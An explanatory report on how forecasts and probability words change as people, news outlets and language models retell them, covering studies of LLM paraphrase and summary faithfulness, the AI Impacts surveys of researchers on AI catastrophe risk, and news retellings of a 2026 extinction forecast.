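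People used a word expressing certainty or doubt, such as "maybe" or "definitely", in 38% of answers when the question contained one, and in 27% when it didn't. Part of this difference may come from the subject, because both speakers tend to hedge about an uncertain topic. But the researchers found a similar effect in the experiment, where they assigned the hedges at random. People who heard words of certainty or doubt in one forecast were about ten percentage points more likely to mention the reliability of the *other* forecast.

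Graeber and colleagues found comparable evidence in television news. They measured how often CNN, Fox and MSNBC used the language of uncertainty in economic news from 2010 to 2024, and compared this with an index of economic uncertainty that other economists had built from newspapers. A channel's language followed the index more closely on days after it had talked about uncertainty more than usual. This suggests that reminders also help broadcasters convey uncertainty. However, the comparison doesn't follow individual forecasts from source to broadcast, so it can't show how much information about a probability the broadcasters lost.

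Expressions of certainty may also be hard to recall because they are so alike. "I'm not so sure" could come up in almost any conversation, unlike a claim about building permits in one city. In the British recordings, expressions of reliability were about 40% more similar to each other in meaning than the claims were. An unusual number might be easier to remember than a stock phrase, but in the experiment with confidence figures, three-quarters of the retellers left the figures out.

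Written reports can lose their qualifications in the same way. Graeber and colleagues cite a 2014 RAND study of the 2002 American intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons. The executive summary omitted several qualifiers that were in the full estimate, and officials treated the estimate's conclusions "increasingly definitively" as the draft moved up the chain of command. Here the change was toward certainty rather than toward the middle. Unlike the strangers who recorded voice messages about an unnamed shop, many of these officials had strong views about Iraq before they read anything. If retellers replace lost information with their own expectations, as the model of Griffiths and colleagues assumes, an audience that already expects the conclusion will find the shortened version more certain than the original.

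### Outside a single chain

In a retelling chain, everyone hears one version and has to pass it on. Real audiences can ignore a message and often hear several versions of the same forecast, and both differences could change the result. On Twitter, for instance, people shared messages about scientific findings less often when the messages expressed more uncertainty, so a hedged version may not be retold enough times to be distorted.

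Mislavsky and Gaertig (2019), in *Combining probability forecasts*, found that people who hear several forecasts combine numbers and words differently. If two advisers each give an event a 60% chance, people tend to average the figures and conclude 60%, but if both advisers say it is "likely", people tend to conclude that it is "very likely". This difference appeared whether people received the forecasts together or one after the other, and for both real and invented events.

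Becoming more confident can be reasonable when two advisers have independent evidence. If one doctor reads a scan, another runs a blood test, and both think a disease is likely, together they have a stronger case than either has alone. But Mislavsky and Gaertig found no consistent evidence that people think verbal forecasts contain more independent information than numerical ones. Two news reports also often have the same source. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance, and two newspapers each call it "likely". Someone who reads both may decide it is "very likely", which people typically take to mean about 85%, although the second article added no evidence.

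Mislavsky and Gaertig also found the same habit for chances below 50%, where two reports that an event is "unlikely" would make it seem very unlikely. This works against the upward drift of small probabilities within a chain of retellings. Which effect is stronger would depend on whether a reader hears one version retold many times or many separate versions. No experiment has yet combined the two.

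## How do language models translate and retell probabilities?

Many forecasts now pass through a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, before they reach a reader. People use these programs to summarize news stories and scientific papers or rewrite them in simpler words. Like a person retelling a forecast, a model may have to put a number into words, interpret someone else's "unlikely", or keep or drop a "may".

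### Numbers for words

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models what probability each of 11 expressions meant, from "impossible" to "certain". They compared the answers with the averages that Mosteller and Youtz had compiled from studies of people. Eleven of the models came from OpenAI, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, and three from Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family. The other five were smaller open models from Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. One version of the test required only a single number, and the other also required an explanation of three or four sentences.

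The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and agreed closely with them about "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the words in between, the models tended to give somewhat higher numbers than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% in the human benchmark. Part of that gap may be due to a low benchmark figure, since other studies of people typically put "possible" at 40 to 50%.

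"Possible" also varied most from model to model. People disagree about it too, with some taking it to mean almost no chance and others about even odds. Several of OpenAI's larger models gave nearly the same number every time they answered without an explanation, but their numbers varied widely when they had to explain. Petridis and colleagues suggest that writing an explanation brought out different interpretations of the word. With only ten answers per model, they couldn't tell whether the answers fell into two groups, as people's do.

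For most other words, explanations made each model's estimates more consistent but no closer to people's. Occasionally they caused large errors. GPT-OSS-20B once put "almost certain" at 1% because it had estimated how often the question's wording would occur in ordinary text.

Models also treat opposite words, such as "likely" and "unlikely", more symmetrically than people do. Changing "will likely not happen" to "is unlikely to happen" lowers a forecast by 15 points in the human benchmark, but by about 4 points in the models' own estimates. A model that swaps one wording for the other may therefore change a forecast more for human readers than it would by the models' estimates.

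Results for older models are mixed. In *Use of probabilistic phrases in a coordination game* (2023), the numbers GPT-4 gave for 23 phrases matched people's numbers at least as closely as people matched one another. But *An evaluation of estimative uncertainty in large language models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people on only some phrases.

### The same words in a medical question

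*Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with questions that a patient might ask. The chatbots often interpreted a probability word without giving a number. ChatGPT-4o and Gemini left the number out about 93% of the time, and Claude 31%. Across the chatbots, numbers were even rarer when the condition was severe or the patient sounded anxious.

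The researchers then required the models to answer with a number. The table shows their answers to calm questions about mild conditions, next to the European Commission's definitions for drug leaflets and averages from studies of people.

| Term | Official meaning | People | Average of four chatbots | Lowest and highest chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01–0.1% | 10% | 4% | 2–6% |
| Common | 1–10% | 59% | 36% | 17–66% |
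| Unlikely | None | 18% | 19% | 18–21% |
| Possible | None | 43% | 30% | 14–56% |
| Likely | None | 72% | 69% | 67–74% |

The chatbots agreed with people and with one another about "likely" and "unlikely", but again disagreed about "possible". This time their average for "possible" was below the human figure. The two studies used different models, so their results are only roughly comparable, but the chatbots may also have taken into account, as people do, how uncommon some medical events are.

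Anxious wording or a severe condition significantly changed the number for 33 of the 40 combinations of chatbot and term. That count doesn't distinguish rises from falls, so it doesn't show whether chatbots have a severity effect like people's.

A model's own assessment of a claim can also affect how it interprets someone else's probability words. Petridis and colleagues describe a 2024 study, led by Catarina Belem, in which models interpreted the same expression as a higher probability when they judged the accompanying statement true than when they judged it false. The difference was much larger in models than in people. A model summarizing a forecast might mix its own estimate with the forecaster's.

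### Words for numbers

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested the opposite conversion, from numbers to words, on nine models. GPT-5.4 was the only large commercial one, and most of the others were small open models. Each model received 100 simulated predictions of an event such as a flood, clustered around a probability between 5% and 95%, and had to pick one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain".

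GPT-5.4 chose the same phrase every time for a given probability. On average, that probability was within 8 percentage points of the middle of the range experts assign to the phrase. Most of the other models were off by 24 to 41 points. All nine models tended to choose phrases that were too strong, though GPT-5.4 overstated by only about one point. Higher stakes had no consistent effect on the models, whereas weather forecasters in experiments gave severe impacts a higher likelihood.

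The models did much worse when they had to describe how certain a prediction was, based on how closely the 100 values agreed. Every model, including GPT-5.4, relied on middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" almost regardless of the data. Stating the relevant figures in the prompt didn't help.

Petridis and colleagues also gave their models a number, asked for a word, and then asked separately what number that word meant. If 30% became "unlikely" and "unlikely" became 20%, the error was 10 points. The average error was 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, 15.0 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and 26.8 for GPT-5.4-nano. A program that always answered 50% would miss by 25 points on average, and four small models did worse.

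Some of this error is unavoidable, because a model that uses few words can return only a few numbers. If it returns *k* evenly spaced values, each stands for a band 100/*k* points wide. A number in the band is on average a quarter of that width from the middle, so the smallest possible average error is 25/*k*. GPT-5.4 used nine values, so its minimum average error is 2.8 points, more than half of its actual error of 5.0.

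### Broader claims in summaries

A summary can change a claim without altering its probability word. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for summaries that dropped a limit on whom a result applied to, moved a past result into the present tense, or turned a finding into advice. One abstract reported that dulaglutide had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo "through 26 weeks" in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary by Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients.

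Summaries by DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 drew such broad conclusions more often than the originals did, by 26 to 73 percentage points depending on the model and prompt. The difference was smaller for Claude models, at −1 to 20 points. Three of the chatbots also summarized full medical articles, and the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high as in human experts' summaries of the same articles. Asking models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion.

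Peters and Chin-Yee did not measure hedges or probabilities, and they note that many of the broadened claims still contained words such as "may". Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that the study shows looser wording rather than exaggerated evidence. That is a fair description of what Peters and Chin-Yee counted, but dropping "through 26 weeks" from a claim is much like dropping the deadline from a forecast.

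### Changes in certainty

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models change how certain a sentence sounds when they rewrite it. They gave models 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. The models had to paraphrase each sentence, rewrite the scientific findings for a newspaper or simplify the radiology sentences for a patient. GPT-5.4-mini then judged whether the original or the new version sounded more certain. In a check with 129 people, its judgments matched the group's average better than a typical person's did, although people often disagreed with each other.

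Even when models only had to paraphrase a scientific finding, they changed its certainty in 38 to 64% of cases. They changed it more in newspaper rewrites. The table gives rounded results for smaller and larger models from three companies. The last column is the difference between the first two.

| Model | Changed certainty in news rewrite | More certain | Less certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 44% | 23% | 21% |
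| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 15% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 32% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75% | 49% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70% | 50% | 20% |

Belem and colleagues conclude that models generally inflate certainty. That fits the Claude and Gemini models, but GPT-5.4 weakened scientific claims about twice as often as it strengthened them, though it mostly strengthened radiology sentences. Human-written news about the same findings changed certainty in 24% of cases, but the journalists worked under different conditions.

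When the models were given three instructions, including one to preserve certainty, the share of news rewrites that altered it fell from 64% to 42%. Increases and decreases in certainty also became about equally common, so the average stayed roughly right even though many individual sentences were still wrong.

*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) counted hedges in transcripts of Japanese medical videos. Summaries lost many conversational hedges and gained a smaller number of formal ones. A summary can therefore contain fewer expressions of doubt than the original speech and still sound more careful.

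A second model may not catch these changes. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) changed one qualifier in each of 80 passages, for example from "roughly" to "exactly". Four models then judged whether the meaning had stayed the same, first with only that change and then with the surrounding sentences reworded too.

| Checking model | Wrongly approved the single change | Wrongly approved it in a reworded passage | With a checklist |
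|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

The checklist prompted the models to look for changes in certainty, frequency and similar details. Without it, DeepSeek identified a change from "often" to "always" in one reworded passage but approved the passage, calling the change "minor".

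### Repeated rewriting

Belem and colleagues also had each model paraphrase its own output five times. Most of the change in certainty for scientific findings came in the first rewrite, but for radiology sentences it kept growing over later rewrites. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one rewrite and 40% after five. These sentences contained about three times as many expressions of uncertainty per word as the scientific findings, so later rewrites had more to remove.

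In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small open models translate English texts into another language and back up to 100 times. They tracked how many of the original facts survived, but did not measure hedges or probabilities. Facts disappeared faster through Thai than through French. In the original version of one news item, a lorry driver was fined after his load wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. By the tenth round, a bus had been fined $50,000, and by the hundredth, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation. The number stayed the same in every round, but its currency and what it described changed. A rewrite could similarly keep the 10% in a forecast but change the event it refers to.

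Instructions also affect how quickly a message changes as AI agents pass it along a chain. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) repeated one such experiment without the original instruction to be accurate, and the message's meaning drifted significantly faster.

### A forecast in a model's summary

No published experiment appears to have tested what probability readers take from a model's summary of a numerical forecast. Existing results suggest that their estimates would depend heavily on whether the summary kept the number. If it did, the main risk would be that it omitted the forecast's deadline or a condition.

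If the summary replaced the number with a word, a model as good as GPT-5.4 would probably choose a suitable one, but readers would interpret it differently. If a 15% forecast became "unlikely", for example, most readers would take it to mean somewhere between 5% and 30%. A better model can't remove that disagreement, because it arises when people read the word.

How a model will retell a forecast that says only that something "may" happen is harder to predict. Judging by their news rewrites, Claude and Gemini models would be more likely to strengthen it than to weaken it, while GPT-5.4 might do the reverse. None of these studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026, and larger models were often, though not always, more faithful than smaller ones from the same company.

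Studies have tested very small probabilities the least. The lowest value that Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested was 5%, and Petridis and colleagues drew their numbers evenly from the whole scale, so few were close to zero. An error of 4.5 percentage points, the average for GPT-5.5, would turn 1% into 5.5%.

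## How have surveys of AI researchers been retold?

Many of the figures that journalists and campaigners quote for the risk of an AI catastrophe come from surveys of AI researchers by the research organization AI Impacts. Retellings of these surveys are unusually easy to check because AI Impacts publishes its exact questions and the anonymized answers.

### What AI Impacts asked

In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 738 (17%) responded (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). In October 2023, it invited authors from five conferences and a journal, offered them $50 each, and received 2,778 responses (15%). In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues call the 2023 survey the largest of AI researchers to date.

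In 2023, nearly every respondent answered two questions about catastrophe. For one, they had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

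The other question was directly about extinction and had three versions, which AI Impacts assigned at random. In the general version, AI Impacts asked respondents how likely "future AI advances" were to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of our species. The loss-of-control version replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third version, new in 2023, added the deadline "within the next 100 years" to the general one.

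| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment (general) | 1,321 | 5% | 16% | 47% |
| The same, from loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19% | 51% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% | 41% |

AI Impacts had also asked three of the questions in 2022, and the medians were the same. That year, 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, and 25% gave it no chance.

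Respondents gave higher probabilities to AI ruining humanity through loss of control than to AI ruining humanity in any way at all, which is inconsistent because the second possibility includes the first. AI Impacts suggested in 2022 that the difference might be due to chance, since different people answered each version, or that people might find a more specific story more convincing. Chance is a poor explanation for the 2023 results, in which the two means differed by 3.2 percentage points. With that many respondents, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred surveys.

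The medians exaggerate the inconsistency. Answers bunch at round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half the respondents say 10% or more. In 2023, 47% gave such an answer to the general version and 51% to the loss-of-control version, so a difference of four percentage points was enough to double the median.

### Four true summaries of the same answers

Suppose ten researchers give the chance of a catastrophe as 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20 and 50%. A journalist could report their answers in at least four ways.

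| Summary | Result | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | Typical AI researcher sees a 5% risk of catastrophe |
| Mean | 10.8% | AI researchers put risk of catastrophe at 11% on average |
| Share who say at least 10% | 40% | Four in ten AI researchers see at least a one-in-ten risk |
| Share who say more than 0% | 90% | Nine in ten AI researchers say catastrophe is possible |

All four headlines are true, but a reader of the first will probably feel much calmer than a reader of the last. The mean is high mainly because of the person who said 50%. Without that answer, the mean would be 6.4% and the median would still be 5%.

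The median is better for describing a typical researcher. The mean is better for someone who has to weigh the risk and has no reason to trust one researcher over another, because it is the probability you would have if you were going to adopt the view of a researcher picked at random. The choice matters even more in the real survey than in this example, since the mean for the general version in 2023 was over three times the median.

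It also matters whether the threshold includes 10% itself. In the example, four people say *at least* 10% but only two say *more than* 10%. Grace and colleagues mix these up themselves, giving the share of respondents who said at least 10% in their abstract but later describing the same respondents as having said "greater than" 10%. The revised version that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published in a journal under the same title in 2025 repeats the mistake. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which reports a separate survey, likewise retells the AI Impacts result as roughly 40% of respondents giving more than 10%. The share who gave more than 10% must be smaller, since 10% is such a natural answer.

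### "Half of AI researchers"

The 2022 survey became famous through a talk by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology. The center lists as one of the talk's main takeaways that "half of AI researchers" see a 10% or greater chance that humans will go extinct because they can't control AI.

The claim comes from the loss-of-control version. Sundin, who criticizes the claim in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, reports that 162 people answered that version and 81 of them gave at least 10%. Harris therefore had the arithmetic right, but he changed half of the people who answered to half of AI researchers and left out "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Even if the 162 were a random sample of the field, the true share could easily have been anywhere from 42 to 58%.

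Others then changed the claim further. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, published in Time, Tegmark (2023) wrote that half of AI researchers put the risk of human extinction from AI at 10% or more. This leaves out loss of control, so it describes the general version of the question, for which the median was 5% and slightly fewer than half can have said 10% or more. That error is small, but later in the article Tegmark changes "half of AI researchers" to "half of all AI researchers" and compares them to half of all astronomers warning about an asteroid.

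BroBible's headline *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct* leaves out the probability. The article quotes Harris's 10%, but someone who reads only the headline may take "could" to mean about 40%, like the median reader in Kucharski's quiz. The headline also gets the share wrong. About three-quarters of respondents thought an extremely bad outcome could happen, since only a quarter gave it no chance.

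The Manila Bulletin attributed the claim to researchers whom Harris and Raskin "spoke to", though AI Impacts had conducted the survey. According to Sundin, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and his co-authors wrote in the New York Times that over 700 academics had answered the question. That was roughly the number who had answered at least part of the survey.

Harris and Raskin also compared AI to an airplane to make the result more vivid. *Video Link*, a forum post about their NBC interview, quotes Raskin asking viewers to imagine that half the engineers who built a plane say there is "a 10% chance that their plane might crash and kill everyone". The interviewer, Lester Holt, replied, "Leave me at the gate!" The post also has a more careful version, in which nearly half of the researchers surveyed saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

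The comparison keeps both numbers but changes who is estimating and what they are estimating. Engineers who have built a plane know that plane, and their 10% applies to the flight about to leave. The researchers were guessing about machines nobody had built, and their guesses covered no fixed period. Sundin compares this to asking the Wright brothers how safe a jumbo jet would be.

Sundin's rebuttal has a similar problem. Sundin writes that, on another question, twice as many people believed in a good outcome as in a bad one. Of the 559 people who answered, 110 gave at least a 50% chance to an *extremely* good outcome, and 50 gave at least that chance to an extremely bad one. Most respondents were in neither group because they had spread their probabilities across several outcomes.

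### "A 5% chance"

When Grace and colleagues released the 2023 results in January 2024, reporters mostly quoted the median. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the headlines were all variations on researchers seeing "a 5 percent chance artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity".

Researchers don't agree on 5%, though a reader could easily conclude from this that they do. One in ten respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25% chance, while 42% gave it less than 5%. A median of 5% means only that at most half the respondents answered below 5% and at most half answered above it. The median would also be 5% if 49% of them had said 0%, 2% had said 5% and 49% had said 90%.

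IT Brew (2024) called 5% the "average estimate" and joked that experts had "only" said 5%. That figure was the median, which some people call an average, but most readers take "average" to be the mean, which was 16% for the question IT Brew described.

FOX 9's *AI brings at least a 5% chance of human extinction* (2024) reports on a survey in which 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The headline leaves out the 58%, so "at least a 5% chance" sounds like a minimum that scientists have established. The text includes the 58% but drops "at least", so it sounds as if more than half of the respondents chose exactly 5%.

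Some errors made researchers sound less worried. Gizmodo reported that about half of the respondents who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones gave extinction a "non-zero" chance. In the survey, 48% of this group gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, so the share above zero must have been higher. A caption in the same article used "some researchers" to describe the 51% who gave loss of control at least a 10% chance.

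A short news story can correctly report the share of respondents, the probability threshold and the condition in one sentence. The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) reported that a majority of respondents saw a 5% or greater chance of an extinction-level event if AI becomes smarter than humans. It did narrow the outcome slightly, from "extremely bad" to an extinction-level event.

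Readers can also mistake a probability for a share of people. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* says that when AI Impacts asked when AI would exceed human performance, the median expert answered 2061 and "10% answered 2026". The 2061 date matches the 2016 survey, whose combined forecast reached a 50% chance in that year. So 2026 is probably the year when that forecast reached a 10% chance, not the answer one in ten experts gave.

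For the 2023 figures, AI Impacts estimated a probability curve for each respondent and averaged the curves, which gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027. The average would have been the same if every respondent had given exactly 10% for that year, even though none of them would have thought it likely by then.

### Extinction or something like it

Nearly every retelling shortens the outcome to "extinction", and AI Impacts did this first. On August 4, 2022, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, summarized the new results under the label "P(doom)=5-10%" in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022). She called one result the chance of "x-risk" from humans failing to control AI and the other the chance of "human extinction from AI in general". Footnotes gave the full wording of both questions, which described the same outcome.

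The shorthand misled at least one reader, who wrote in a comment that medians of 10% and 5% had at first seemed unsurprising. "X-risk" (existential risk) usually covers more than extinction, so a higher number for it would make sense. The reader learned only from the footnotes that the 10% was for the narrower question.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a later reply to critics, Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of respondents' probability was for literal extinction. Some respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments. Suppose a researcher sees a 1% chance that AI kills everyone and a 4% chance that it permanently takes control from people who go on living. The researcher would correctly answer 5% to the general version of the question, which covers both outcomes. A headline about "a 5% chance of extinction" would then give a figure five times the researcher's estimate of extinction.

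### Do the respondents represent the field?

Sundin's main objection is that AI Impacts contacted 4,271 people and only 162 answered the question Harris quoted, which he calls a 4% response rate. AI Impacts replies that most respondents never saw that question, because each person got a random selection of questions to keep the survey short. Over 90% of the people who saw any given question answered it. This is a good reply. If a pollster interviews 1,000 people and asks a random 250 of them about taxes, that question has a smaller sample but not a lower response rate.

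AI Impacts also argues that people who disliked the questions can't have skewed the results by leaving, because 95% of respondents finished the 2023 survey. But Harris and Tegmark were quoting the 2022 survey, which only 73% of respondents finished, according to Grace and colleagues. If everyone who left early would have given less than 10%, the share giving at least 10% would fall from about half to about 37%. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that the defense is weaker for the 2022 survey, which caused the argument.

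The larger uncertainty is about the people who didn't respond. Suppose 15% of the researchers a survey contacts respond, and half of those give an estimate of at least 10%. The true share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 7.5%, if none of the others would have given such an estimate, to 92.5%, if all of them would have. The survey's results therefore represent the field only if the people who didn't respond think roughly like those who did.

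There is some evidence that the survey's results don't simply reflect worried researchers being more likely to respond. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so worried researchers had no special reason to accept. Only 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had given the subject little or very little thought, the median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was still 5%. This last figure is the most persuasive evidence because it shows that committed worriers didn't produce the median, though it can't show what people who don't answer surveys think.

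Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she ignored her invitation to the survey because she generally doesn't do extra work for strangers who email her. She suspected that busy, senior people were underrepresented. They may have been, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to how likely respondents thought an extremely bad outcome was.

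Other differences between groups affect the results in opposite directions. Women were about two-thirds as likely to respond as invitees overall, and those who responded expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were also less likely to respond, but they gave higher probabilities to extinction or disempowerment.

Mitchell's other criticism was that AI Impacts didn't invite authors from the two main conferences on AI and ethics. Even a 100% response rate wouldn't fix that, because the criticism is about who counts as an AI researcher. A reporter can describe the group accurately as "researchers who published at six major AI venues", though this makes a much duller headline than "AI researchers".

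### Do the questions raise the numbers?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey's questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American that many of them were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and objected that some made respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built.

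The question with that assumption had the lowest mean, at 9%, compared with 16% for the general version, even though the assumption should raise the estimates of respondents who doubt that anyone will build such machines. A plausible reason is that the question asked people to divide 100% among five outcomes, three of them fairly mild, while the general version had a single blank. Dietterich may have been wrong about the direction of this effect, but the result supports his broader concern that the form of a question changes the answer.

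Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He complained that it asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. More detail might not have lowered the estimates, though, because the version of the question that named a cause got the highest ones. AI Impacts points out that half the respondents answered questions about everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction.

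Critics also note that AI Impacts has received money from backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and often treats AI as a threat to human survival. Grace answers that such work can easily get funding without trying to please anyone, and that much of the money went to paying respondents to reduce bias. The funding is a reason to read the survey questions carefully.

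The strongest evidence about wording comes from a separate 2023 study, in which Karger and colleagues asked college graduates to estimate the chance of extinction from AI. Some first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the ordinary way.

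Grace doubts that AI researchers would react so strongly, because someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% would presumably round it to 0 or 1%, not 5%. Also, respondents who had thought a lot about the subject, and so had probably come across other rare risks, gave similar or slightly higher numbers than the rest. These points are reasonable for people who already have a number in mind, but a researcher who has never considered the question may form an opinion only when asked to fill in a percentage, and the scale could then affect the opinion itself. Running the lightning version with AI researchers would help settle this.

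Scientific American's headline states that the survey "exaggerates" the risk, which is a stronger claim than the article supports. The line beneath it says that the survey "may have been biased" toward alarm, and the critics in the article give reasons to suspect bias, but none of them had measured any.

### Other samples and other questions

Surveys with different respondents and wording have produced very different numbers. The table includes several earlier surveys that Grace and colleagues review and a more recent one from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

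| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records (2022) | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same project (2022) | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| 524 machine learning researchers (2019) | Extremely bad outcome of high-level machine intelligence | 2% |
| 1,321 AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey (2023) | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
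| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, before it began | Extinction or severe disempowerment, slightly reworded | 40–60% |

The Harvard organizers adapted their question from the general version, and their audience's mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers. The organizers list several likely causes of the gap. The people at the event had chosen to come and were a different population from the researchers. The organizers had also added a parenthetical containing the word "unimpeded" to the question, their audience picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and AI had advanced considerably in the two years between the surveys. With so many differences, the comparison can't show whether researchers had become more worried.

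Some surveys don't ask for a probability. In a 2022 survey, 36% of 327 computational linguistics researchers agreed it was "plausible" that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The 36% is the share of researchers who agreed, and it implies no particular level of risk because "plausible" and "could" are both compatible with very low odds. BroBible retold this as 36% believing that AI could "some day" cause a nuclear-level catastrophe, which drops the time limit.

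Confusing the median with the mean changes the AI Impacts estimate by a factor of about three, while the medians in the table differ by a factor of more than a hundred. A retelling that credits a number only to "experts" can therefore mislead people far more by leaving out who answered and what they were asked than by using the wrong average.

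## How did one forecast of "more than 10%" change in the news in September 2026?

On September 8, 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, posted a forecast about human extinction on the social network X. (Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.) News sites in several countries retold the forecast within two days. The post is short and public, so anyone can compare the retellings with it.

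### The original forecast

Hubinger was responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had announced his resignation from Anthropic that day. Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives" in a race toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and said the people developing the technology sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His post passed 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for a similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Coxon's warning contained no probability, so the number people repeated came from Hubinger.

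Maxwell (2026) quotes Hubinger's response in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to find one.

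Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* also quotes a second post, in which Hubinger called the risk from present models low. He worried instead about "superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement", a process in which AI systems build ever more capable successors.

The first post is a nearly complete forecast. In it, Hubinger gives his own probability, more than 10%, that AI will kill all humans by about September 2036. He attaches no condition, so the figure is most naturally read as his overall estimate, which already allows for the chance that someone solves the problem in time.

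The second post explains where the danger would come from, but doesn't make the number conditional on superintelligence. If Hubinger put the chance of superintelligence within the decade at 50% and saw no risk of extinction without it, his probability of extinction *given* superintelligence would have to be more than 20%. He doesn't appear to have said how likely he thinks superintelligence is, or how far above 10% his estimate is.

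Two details in the posts help explain later mistakes. Hubinger used "we" when stating the belief that AI could kill everyone, but "I personally" when giving the number. Coxon's deadline, the end of the decade, is about six years earlier than Hubinger's.

### What the retellings kept and changed

By 9:30 that evening, California time, the journalist Yashar Ali had accurately summarized the forecast on Substack, writing that Hubinger saw a greater than 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade (Ali, 2026). Many news organizations also kept the number. CBS News' headline was *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, and Tom's Hardware's was *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) kept the number but put the whole paraphrase in quotation marks, as if Hubinger had written those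 words.

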